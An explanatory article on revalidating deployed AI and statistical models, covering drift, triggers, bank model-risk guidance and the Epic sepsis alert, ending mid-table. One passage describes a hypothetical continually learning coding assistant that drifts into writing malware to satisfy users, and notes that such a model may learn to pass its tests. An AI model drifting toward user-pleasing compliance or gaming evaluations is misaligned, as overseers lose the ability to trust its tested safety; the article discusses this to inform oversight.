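# Revalidating deployed AI systems: schedules, triggers and records

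## How test evidence about a deployed AI system goes out of date

Revalidation means testing an AI system again while it is in use, to check whether an earlier conclusion about it still holds. Organisations need it because a test result describes a system on the day of the test, and both the system and its surroundings keep changing. For example, a retailer might build a customer-service assistant on a language model rented from a supplier, connect it to the order database and test it in January. The assistant answers enough questions about deliveries and returns correctly and refuses to give out other customers' details, so the retailer puts it on its website.

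By September, the retailer has opened in a second country, where customers ask different questions. The supplier has replaced the model with a newer version. In January the assistant could only look up orders, but the retailer's engineers have since given it a tool that pays refunds. Security researchers have also published a way to hide instructions in an email so that assistants of this type obey them. Nobody has shown that the assistant is now worse, and it might well be better, but the January result is no longer enough to tell.

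Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) call this evidence decay in *Beyond Component Testing*. They point out that a claim made at release can go out of date even if the system still passes every release-time test. The retailer could rerun all its January tests, pass them, and still know nothing about refunds. Their study maps 262 papers on validating agentic systems, meaning AI systems that act over several steps, often with tools. Only 14 (5.3%) are mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 about how such systems behave. That imbalance is large, though only one reviewer screened the papers and the counts measure the volume of research rather than its quality.

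### Dates, events and observation

The simplest policy is a calendar review, which revalidates the system after a fixed period whether or not anyone knows of a change. Its weakness is that changes can go untested for months. If the retailer reviews the assistant every January and the supplier swaps the model at a random point in the year, the new model runs for six months on average before it is tested. A fixed interval would suit evidence that lost its value gradually. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) draws the loss as a smooth exponential curve, but only as a heuristic, and acknowledges that real decay often comes in jumps, for instance when regulation shifts or a competing system appears.

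Sudden changes are the reason to use triggers. A trigger is an event or measurement, defined in advance, that requires revalidation before the next calendar review. Examples could be the supplier announcing a new model version or customers disputing more than 2% of the week's refunds. Defining triggers in advance matters because, after an awkward event, a team under pressure to keep a service running can usually find a reason not to count it.

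However, a trigger works only if someone has listed the event in advance and notices when it happens. A supplier may change a model without announcing it, and twenty prompt edits, each too small to matter on its own, may together change an assistant's behaviour substantially. Several recent proposals therefore combine scheduled reviews with event triggers. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes reviewing evidence when its period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. He acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method empirically. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aircraft certification, proposes that a governance document state which events end its validity, when revalidation is due even if none of them occur, and also who is responsible for starting it.

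Monitoring is the continuous or frequent observation of a system in use. It can show that revalidation is needed but does not replace it. The retailer's logs contain only the questions customers happened to ask, and mostly do not record what the right answers would have been. A month without recorded harm also proves little, because it may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check an automated alert before treating it as evidence that a system has got worse.

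### Drift, and why rerunning the old test may miss it

Engineers use the word "drift" for several different things. Write x for a customer's message, y for the correct answer and f(x) for the assistant's reply. The assistant's error rate is then

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(f(x) ≠ y | x)

The assistant's error rate is the sum, over all possible messages, of how often customers send each message multiplied by how often the reply to it is wrong. This rate can change if the mix of messages, the correct answers or the assistant changes.

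*Input drift* is a change in the data a system receives, compared with the data its developers tested it on. For example, a customer service assistant might get 2% of delivery questions and 10% of returns questions wrong. In January, its developers tested it on four delivery questions for every returns question and measured an error rate of 3.6%. If customers now send equal numbers of both, the error rate is 6%, although the assistant answers each type of question as accurately as before.

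*Concept drift* occurs when the correct answer to the same input changes. Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. If a customer asks whether she can return shoes she bought three weeks ago, the correct answer changes from yes to no.

*Behaviour drift* is a change in a system's outputs for the same inputs, usually because someone altered a model, prompt, tool or serving system. For example, an assistant that used to ask for an order number before discussing an order might stop asking after the supplier updates its model.

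Rerunning the January test works well for finding behaviour drift but poorly for finding anything else. It misses input drift because it uses January's questions in January's proportions. Worse, its answer key still lists the outdated 30-day return period, so an assistant that gives every customer that wrong answer will get full marks.

The retailer can detect input drift from the messages alone, by comparing this month's with January's statistically, but it can detect concept drift only if somebody supplies correct answers. The European Union's course text *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* likewise says that teams can track input statistics continuously but can measure accuracy only where they know the correct answers. Input drift is still a reasonable trigger because, as *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) notes, a change in the inputs commonly brings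 a change in the correct answers.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint probability of inputs and answers, P(x) × P(y | x), which includes input drift. Other authors call input drift "virtual" or "covariate" drift and reserve "real drift" or "concept shift" for a change in P(y | x). The narrow sense is more useful for deciding what to test.

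### When only the knowledge has changed

A vulnerability disclosure is a private or public report of a flaw that an attacker could use against a system. The hidden-instruction attack on the retailer's assistant is a prompt injection, an attack in which an AI system treats text it should read as data as an instruction. The disclosure is not drift, because the assistant did not change when researchers published the attack and already had the flaw in January. The January conclusion about security meant only that the assistant resisted the attacks the testers tried, and the retailer now knows of one they didn't try.

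Publishing an attack may also raise the risk, since other people can copy it. Srivastava makes a related point about misuse in general, that the rate of attempts responds to the system and its safeguards, so a test result holds only for the effort and the version tested. Drift measurements give no warning, because messages and replies look the same until somebody uses the attack. The published report therefore has to be the trigger for revalidation, so somebody at the retailer must be reading such reports.

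### What calls for a fresh look, and how large a one

Published lists of changes that should prompt a re-test overlap a good deal. Owotogbe and colleagues name model updates, retraining, changes in deployment, failures and newly reported attacks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* includes tools, users and authority, and Srivastava counts prompts and permissions among the components to watch. Applied to the assistant, they come to roughly this:

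| Change | Example | Earlier conclusion now in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier installs a new version | Nearly all of them, since every reply depends on the model |
| Prompt | Engineers rewrite the standing instructions | What the assistant refuses, and when it hands over to a person |
| Tool | The order database starts to return dates in another format | Every answer that relies on a lookup |
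| Permission | The assistant may now pay refunds | How much harm a wrong reply can do |
| Data | The retailer rewrites its help pages | Correctness on the topics those pages cover |
| Users | The shop opens in a second country | The error rate measured on the old mix of questions |
| Incident | One customer sees another's address | That the tests covered this kind of failure |
| New attack | Researchers publish the email trick | Resistance to attack |

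A targeted re-test covers only the conclusions that a change puts in doubt, while a full one re-evaluates the whole system. Targeted re-tests rely heavily on regression tests, which an organisation keeps and reruns after each change to check that known failures have not returned. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, minor changes may need only targeted regression testing, whereas changes to a system's physical authority, its exposure to hazards or its core behaviour may need a renewed evaluation. For the retailer, correcting a delivery fee on a help page calls for a few test questions about delivery fees, while giving the system the power to pay out money calls for much more testing.

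Cost is the obvious argument for keeping re-tests small. In the summer of 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 128 practitioners about their draft requirements, and 83.6% agreed that organisations should reassess robustness continuously or when triggered. The written comments favoured re-testing in proportion to risk over repeating tests after every change; one respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". However, 57% of the sample were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. The survey shows that risk-based re-testing is popular, but an opinion survey can't show whether it catches enough failures.

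The argument against a targeted re-test is that it depends on somebody's judgement of what the change can affect, and that judgement may be wrong. Mirto and colleagues stress that failures in agentic systems often arise from the way model, memory and tools work together. A new model might pass every test of its conversation and still send a refund tool an amount in the wrong currency. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes how aviation certification puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who has to show that a change leaves the certification objectives unaffected. Under the same rule, an AI team would have to justify choosing a targeted re-test over a larger one.

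### Systems that learn while in use

So far the retailer has at least been able to say which assistant it tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this may not last. Developers today train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so conversations with users don't change them. A test of the model therefore stays valid until the developer issues the next version.

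Under continual learning, a model's weights keep changing after release. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Before release, testers establish that it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to refusals, mostly for honest reasons, and the model gradually learns that giving way satisfies users. Over thousands of exchanges it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. A trigger that waits for a new version number never fires, because there is no new version.

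One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how far the model may move from its tested state before it must be re-evaluated. The Initiative acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. Constant testing also has a problem, because a model that learns from every exchange learns from the tests too and may just get better at passing them.

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Milder versions of the problem are already common. The European Union text, drawing on a 2022 book by Huyen, notes that some companies update their models several times a day. Many assistants also store notes from past conversations. The Initiative distinguishes these notes from continual learning because an operator can delete a bad document but cannot reliably delete a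 pattern from the model's weights. That difference matters for repairs but less for the age of the evidence, since Mirto and colleagues list accumulated memory among the ways a claim made at release goes out of date.

### What a run of clean trials shows

A language model can answer the same question differently each time it is asked, so testers repeat trials and count failures. Often they find none, but they can calculate how high the failure rate could still plausibly be.

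Suppose that the assistant fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which this chance is 5%. With any higher failure rate, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call p the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 60 clean trials it is 4.9%, or 5% by the short formula. Srivastava gives the numbers for stricter targets: 299 clean trials to get below 1%, and 2,995 to get below 0.1%. (A two-sided 95% interval has a higher upper end, 6.0% for the same 60 trials, so it is worth checking which of the two a test report uses.)

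An assistant that passes 60 trials without a failure may never fail, but the result is also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the actual rate. An assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass all 60 trials about 55% of the time, and at 1,000 refund requests a day it would make about ten mistakes daily.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Sixty rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to sixty. Testing sixty questions typical of January's customers can't establish an upper limit on the error rate for September's customers. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by searching for a message that works instead of sending a typical one. If the supplier replaces the model, the retailer also can't add 60 new clean trials to the 60 old ones and claim 120, unless it has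 good reason to think the failure rate stayed the same.

### Two questions for any deployed system

An organisation that keeps an AI system in use needs to decide what triggers a new test and what record to keep afterwards. The triggers are dates, events and thresholds, and a named person has to act on them.

Alongside the score, the record needs a configuration record, which lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards to which a test result applies. Without one, nobody can tell whether "passed, January" refers to the assistant now on the website, or which conclusions a later change has affected. The retailer may be unable to get some of these details because the supplier holds them. After two practitioners raised this gap with them, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that auditors identify the outside models and services a system depends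 on and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. A record may also include an evidence expiry, the date after which a test result may no longer support a decision to keep the system in use.

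## Bank models: from annual review to intervals set by risk

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors asked banks to review every model at least once a year. A typical bank model is far simpler than the retailer's assistant. It uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay a loan. It still goes out of date, because applicants and the economy change and data vendors revise what they supply. In April 2026 the supervisors dropped the yearly minimum and left banks to set review intervals according to risk.

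The yearly minimum came from *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It asked banks to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted", to determine whether it was working as intended and whether its existing validation was sufficient. Banks use "validation" to mean checking that a model performs as expected, before its first use and afterwards. The yearly review therefore did not have to be a full re-test. A reviewer could read a year of monitoring reports, conclude that the last validation still held and sign it off.

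The OCC had already begun to loosen the rule for smaller banks. In October 2025, it promised not to give community banks negative feedback solely because of how often or how broadly they validated their models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). The OCC defines community banks as those with less than $30 billion in assets.

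On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text for banks of all sizes with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The timing and frequency of validation now vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much the bank changes it, the limits of the data and "other practical constraints", and the agencies set no minimum frequency.

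### The two texts compared

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Review each model at least once a year | Frequency varies with the model |
| Monitoring | Check whether new products, clients or market conditions call for adjusting or replacing the model | Much the same check; how often to report depends on the model, the new data available and what is at stake |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare outputs with what actually happened, as often as the forecast horizon allows | Compare outputs with what actually happened, in a form that suits the model and the data |
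| Independent challenge | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in the result | Challengers need enough independence to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Inventory | Banks should list models in use, in development or recently retired | Keeping information on models in use or in development is common industry practice |
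| Documentation | Detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the model works and where it fails | Adequate to keep operations going and to track recommendations, responses and exceptions |
| Vendor models | Validate them like the bank's own | Validate them too, even though the vendor may withhold code, data or method |

The 2026 guidance keeps most of the substance of the 2011 guidance. Both texts, for example, rely on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who know enough to find a model's faults and have enough standing to get them fixed. The wording is weaker, as is the yearly date for review. In 2011 the agencies mostly wrote about what banks "should" do, whereas in 2026 they mostly describe "sound practice".

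The change matters most for triggers. In 2011 the agencies wrote that when a model's results keep falling outside the bank's own limits, adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model "is warranted". In 2026 they changed this to "may be warranted", which gives the bank more room to decide that no action is needed.

The 2026 text goes further in separating important models from unimportant ones. The agencies call a model material if the bank relies on it for large portfolios or for serious purposes, such as meeting regulatory requirements. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. For example, a bank might use a model to choose which customers receive a leaflet about savings accounts, where a mistake only wastes some postage. If the bank later uses the same model to set credit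 limits, the old validation no longer covers what the model does, even though the model hasn't changed. SR 26-2 treats extending a model to a new use as a reason to consider further analysis, which makes a change of use one of the clearest triggers in the text.

### What a model inventory is for

Schedules and triggers don't help with a model that everyone has forgotten is running. A model inventory is a central list of a bank's models, with enough information about each to judge its risks. At its simplest, it gives validators a record of which models exist, who is responsible for each one and when someone last checked it.

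The list also shows which models share a weakness. Suppose a bank's models for mortgages, credit cards and car loans all use repayment histories from the same credit bureau. If the bureau changes how it records late payments, the bank can look up which models use that data and re-test all three. Without the list, the mortgage team might fix its own model and not think to tell the other teams. In SR 26-2, the agencies ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods.

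The 2026 description no longer includes recently retired models. A bank may still need the last test results for such a model if it has to explain a loan it refused two years ago, or if it brings the model back because the replacement failed.

Many banks seem to have trouble with the basics of model governance. Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle* reports a survey with Risk.net in which 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks described their governance as mature, defined as having a central inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks rated themselves, so the true shares could well be lower. Purchased software makes the inventory harder to maintain. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* advises banks to include AI functions embedded in vendors' products, because a vendor can add such functions or replace the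 model behind them without changing the contract.

### Who and what the new guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is non-binding. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it uses many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking.

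The largest gap is in footnote 3, where the agencies exclude generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which takes actions) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning models stay in scope. The guidance therefore doesn't cover an assistant that can move customers' money, although supervisors have advised banks on credit-scoring formulas for fifteen years. Banks still have to decide for themselves what controls the excluded systems need.

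According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and on banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have published it by 4 December 2026. The FDIC did issue a separate request late in the year, but according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, it covers how the FDIC examines banks' information technology, including how banks patch software and respond to AI threats. Beyond the announced subject, it is therefore still unknown what the agencies will ask about validating AI models.

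In November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners named after the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework covers generative and agentic systems and puts no new requirements on banks. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts (OCC, 2026).

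According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or a vendor's modifications can change its behaviour. Steptoe adds that giving an agent more authority can change its risk even if the model stays the same, as happened when the retailer let its assistant pay refunds. These are sensible triggers, but neither the framework nor the April guidance says how often a bank must test such an agent.

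### Working out an interval

A bank that sets its own intervals needs a way to choose them. Reliability engineers have a similar problem with equipment whose faults stay hidden until someone inspects it, such as an emergency generator. Inspecting it every day wastes money, but if they wait five years between inspections, it may not work when they need it. *Optimum Checking Procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963), the classic treatment in inspection theory, balances the cost of each check against the cost of the time a failure goes unnoticed. A simple version of this approach, extended to allow for tests that sometimes miss a fault, also works for models.

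Suppose harmful changes arrive at random at an average rate L, and each costs the bank h per unit of time until somebody finds it. The bank tests the model at a fixed interval T. Each test costs c and finds a harmful change with probability p.

On average a change arrives halfway between two tests, so the wait for the next test is T/2. Finding the change takes 1/p tests on average. With p = 0.8, for example, it takes 1.25 tests. The bank therefore waits for an average of 1/p − 1 further intervals after that next test. The mean time to discovery is

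T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Per unit of time, the bank spends c/T on testing and loses L × h × T(1/p − 1/2) to changes it has not yet found. A longer interval saves on tests but lets the damage run for longer. To find the cheapest interval, differentiate the total cost with respect to T and set the result to zero:

−c/T² + L h (1/p − 1/2) = 0

T = √( c / (L h (1/p − 1/2)) )

In an invented example, each test costs $4,000, harmful changes arrive twice a year, and a test finds a change 80% of the time. If an undiscovered change costs $1,000 a day, the cheapest interval between tests is about 31 days. If it costs $100 a day, the interval is about 99 days. A tenfold drop in the daily cost makes the interval only about three times longer, because the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of that cost.

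| Damage per day | Cheapest interval | Yearly cost at that interval | Yearly cost with one test a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 31 days | $94,000 | $552,000 |
| $100 | 99 days | $30,000 | $59,000 |
| $1 | 987 days | $3,000 | $4,500 |

With these inputs, testing exactly once a year is cheapest only if an undiscovered change costs about $7 a day.

Banks don't know L or h precisely, but rough estimates work fairly well. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by 25%, so a bank could misjudge the daily damage by a factor of four and face only that increase. It can estimate L from its records of past problems, and p by planting known faults in a copy of the model and counting how many the tests catch.

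The formula's assumptions need more care than its inputs. It assumes that changes arrive at a steady rate, that damage grows in proportion to time, that the bank repairs a fault as soon as it finds one, and that tests raise no false alarms. It also assumes that only a scheduled test can find a change. If customer complaints would reveal a change within a week, the bank can test less often.

The weakest assumption is that each test has a fresh 80% chance of finding the fault. A test that misses a fault in March will often miss it in April for the same reason. For example, a test set built on old loans may contain no self-employed applicants, so it will never show that the model misjudges them. If the test can't detect 20% of harmful changes at all, the bank will not find them however often it repeats the test. Finding them requires a better test, so spending the money on a shorter interval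 would be a mistake.

### The argument over a yearly minimum

The argument for dropping the minimum is that effort should follow risk. Validators have limited time, and testing the leaflet model leaves them less of it for mortgages. In the example, yearly tests cost about $1,600 a year more than necessary for each model with damage of $1 a day. A bank with a thousand such models would waste about $1.6 million a year.

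Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a broader argument of this kind in October 2026. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports her account of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Between 2019 and the failure, supervisors had 54 formal findings open against the bank, and none dealt with the interest-rate and liquidity risks at the core of its collapse. This example concerns supervisors' findings about a bank rather than a bank's tests of its models. Bowman also said that supervisors knew of the main risks at least nine months before the failure, so the larger problem was that nobody acted on what they knew, which a different schedule would not have fixed.

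Even with the yearly minimum, banks could test their important models every month, and SR 11-7 expected them to review more often where necessary. The savings from dropping the minimum therefore come only from the models that matter least. These savings may be smaller than the example suggests, because the yearly review could be much lighter than a full re-test.

The case for keeping a minimum review frequency is that anyone can check it. An examiner needs only two dates to see that a bank is late. She would have to work through the bank's reasoning to judge whether 20 months is a reasonable interval for a particular model, and the bank knows far more about the model than she does. A fixed date is also harder to postpone. When the interval depends on risk, a manager with a backlog can usually persuade himself that a model is low-risk and its review can wait.

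A minimum also protects against bad estimates. Suppose the bank mistakes the model with damage of $1,000 a day for one with damage of $1 a day. The formula then gives an interval of 987 days, and the bank loses about $1.5 million a year on average. A yearly test would cut that to $552,000, which is still far from ideal.

Such errors are most likely when business is good. The agencies warned in SR 11-7 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in calm conditions, and that validation is an important check at those times. But if the bank bases the interval on recent experience, it will have recorded few harmful changes and little damage after several quiet years, so its estimates of L and h will fall and the interval will grow, possibly just before a recession.

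It is hard to tell how far either side is right in practice. The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback for the 2026 revision but publish no figures on how many faults the yearly reviews caught. On the arguments alone, a long maximum interval for unimportant models and a short one for important models looks better than a one-year limit for every model or no limit at all. SR 26-2 does not prevent a bank from setting such limits itself and recording each model's next due date in the inventory. An examiner could then at least check whether the bank met its own dates.

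An examiner may not be able to do much about a missed date. In October 2026, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She was concerned with AI-enabled risk in general rather than validation intervals, but her objection applies to them too, because a bank has less reason to respect a due date if it expects no criticism for missing it.

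### The population stability index as a trigger

Outcomes are the best evidence that a credit model has gone wrong, but they arrive late. A bank has to wait a year to find out how well a model predicted twelve-month defaults on this month's loans, whereas a hospital may learn within days whether a prediction about a patient was right. Banks therefore also watch for input drift, which they can measure as soon as applications come in.

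A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides an input into bins and compares the share of applicants now in each bin, a, with the share it expected from earlier data, e. The index is

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where the sum runs over the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. If a bin has gained applicants, both factors are positive. If it has lost them, both are negative. Either way the product is positive, so gains in one bin can't cancel losses in another. If the shares have not changed, the index is zero. The formula breaks down if a bin is empty, so analysts usually merge sparse bins first.

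For example, suppose a bank sorts applicants by debt-to-income ratio into four bands, set so that each held 25% of past applicants. This quarter the bands hold 15%, 25%, 25% and 35% of applicants, from the highest ratio to the lowest.

| Band | Expected | Observed | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most debt | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| More than average | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Less than average | 25% | 25% | 0 |
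| Least debt | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.085 |

Analysts customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, investigate one between 0.1 and 0.25, and regard one above 0.25 as a large shift. The example, at 0.085, would count as stable. A bank might make 0.25 a trigger for revalidation.

These thresholds are rules of thumb, and their statistical basis is weak because they ignore the number of applicants. For small shifts, ln(a/e) is close to (a − e)/e, so the PSI is close to Σ (a − e)²/e. Multiplying that sum by the number of applicants, n, gives the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of whether a difference could be due to chance. If the applicant population has not changed and the expected shares are exact, the PSI will therefore average about (number of bins − 1)/n.

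With ten bins and only 100 applicants, that average is 0.09, which almost reaches the first threshold even with no shift. With 10,000 applicants it is 0.0009, so a PSI of 0.01 would be clear evidence of a real shift, even though it falls below the customary thresholds. The 0.085 in the example is hard to interpret without knowing n. From 100 applicants it is only slightly more than chance would produce one time in twenty, but from 10,000 it can't plausibly be chance.

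Even a real shift does not necessarily make decisions worse. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 12%, 6%, 3% and 1% for the four bands, these predictions are still accurate, and the bank lends to everyone. The overall default rate would be 5.5% with the old mix of applicants and 4.4% with the new one. If the shift had gone the other way, with 35% of applicants in the most indebted band and 15% in the least, the PSI would again be 0.085, but 6.6% of borrowers would default. The index measures how far the mix has moved, but not whether the move is good or bad.

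The PSI can also stay at zero while concept drift makes the model's predictions inaccurate, for instance if a recession causes people with the same debts and incomes to default twice as often.

The best response to an alert on input drift is therefore to look at which bins have moved. If the new applicants resemble people the bank has lent to for years, a brief check may be enough. If they come from a group that was rare in the original test data, the original result is weak evidence of how the model performs on them, and the model needs a new test.

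A bank can also choose a threshold by working backwards from a consequence it cares about. Suppose it approved the loan model on the understanding that no more than 6% of borrowers would default. If 4.5% of all applicants shifted from the least indebted band to the most indebted, the default rate would reach that limit. The PSI would then be about 0.017, far below the customary threshold of 0.1, so this bank should set its trigger on the expected default rate instead.

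## Hospital prediction models: drift after deployment and pre-approved updates

Hospitals often learn the outcomes of their predictions much sooner than banks do, so they can measure a model's errors more directly. The best-documented case is an alert for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the alert in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient from 0 to 100 based on their record, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

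### A poor result that was not drift

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, about 7%. At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It therefore missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Of the 843 it correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an alert could have helped most.

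Researchers usually measure how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

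Most of the gap seems to come from what each side counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing records, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a clinical definition and left out scores produced after a doctor had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

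Epic's performance figure did not hold for Michigan's patients and outcome definition, which a local test before launch could have shown. The result is sometimes mistaken for evidence of drift, but there is no sign that the model had ever worked better at Michigan.

### The alerts rise, and a hospital switches them off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses had complained about their number. This time the hospital's patients had changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it.

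Part of that rise occurred because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. However, cancelling operations can't by itself raise the total number of alerts, which rose from 953 to 1,363 a day even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. One of them chaired the hospital committee that made it. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would have suggested a bacterial infection before the pandemic could now be a symptom of COVID-19, which is concept drift. They call the alerts spurious, but Wong and colleagues counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, so the count can't confirm this. It does show a heavier workload, which could justify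 a pause anyway, because nurses with no time to check alerts gain little even from accurate ones.

The hospital acted on complaints from staff, without waiting for a formal measurement. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy and telling the people who send them what happened next. Their checklist also covers changes that are easier to miss than a pandemic:

| Change | Example | How the hospital could notice |
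|---|---|---|
| Record software | A routine update redefines a variable the model uses | Compare the model's inputs and outputs before and after the update |
| Diagnosis codes | The hospital moves to a new coding system | IT staff flag any change that feeds into a model |
| Patients | A city hospital takes over rural practices | Track who the patients are |
| Treatment | Wider use of statins lowers the risk of heart disease | Compare predicted risk with actual outcomes |
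| Payment | Higher payments for sepsis lead to more recorded diagnoses | Ask coding staff about coming changes |

### The second version

Michigan later turned the alerts back on. It was using them when it installed the second version of Epic's model in November 2024, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). That version, which Epic released in 2022, uses a different kind of statistical model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients.

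The study tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. That was about twice the share for the old version, though most alerts were still false.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the share caught to about 42%.

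Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to reach 60%, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. The same score therefore meant different things at different hospitals. Because each site had tuned its own copy of the model, a test at one hospital was weak evidence of how the model performed at another.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, running 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan result. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the original also performed poorly in two county emergency departments, where it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases.

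### Measuring drift once outcomes are known

A hospital that knows which patients developed sepsis can check a model's discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination*, which AUROC measures, is how well the model ranks patients by risk. *Calibration* is how closely its predicted risks match how often sepsis occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a 10% risk each, about 20 of them should develop sepsis.

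Suppose that a hospital uses a model that predicts risk as a percentage, and compares a month's predictions with what happened to 1,000 patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected cases | Actual cases | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 21 | 3% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 30 | 15% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 45 | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 64 | 96 | 9.6% |

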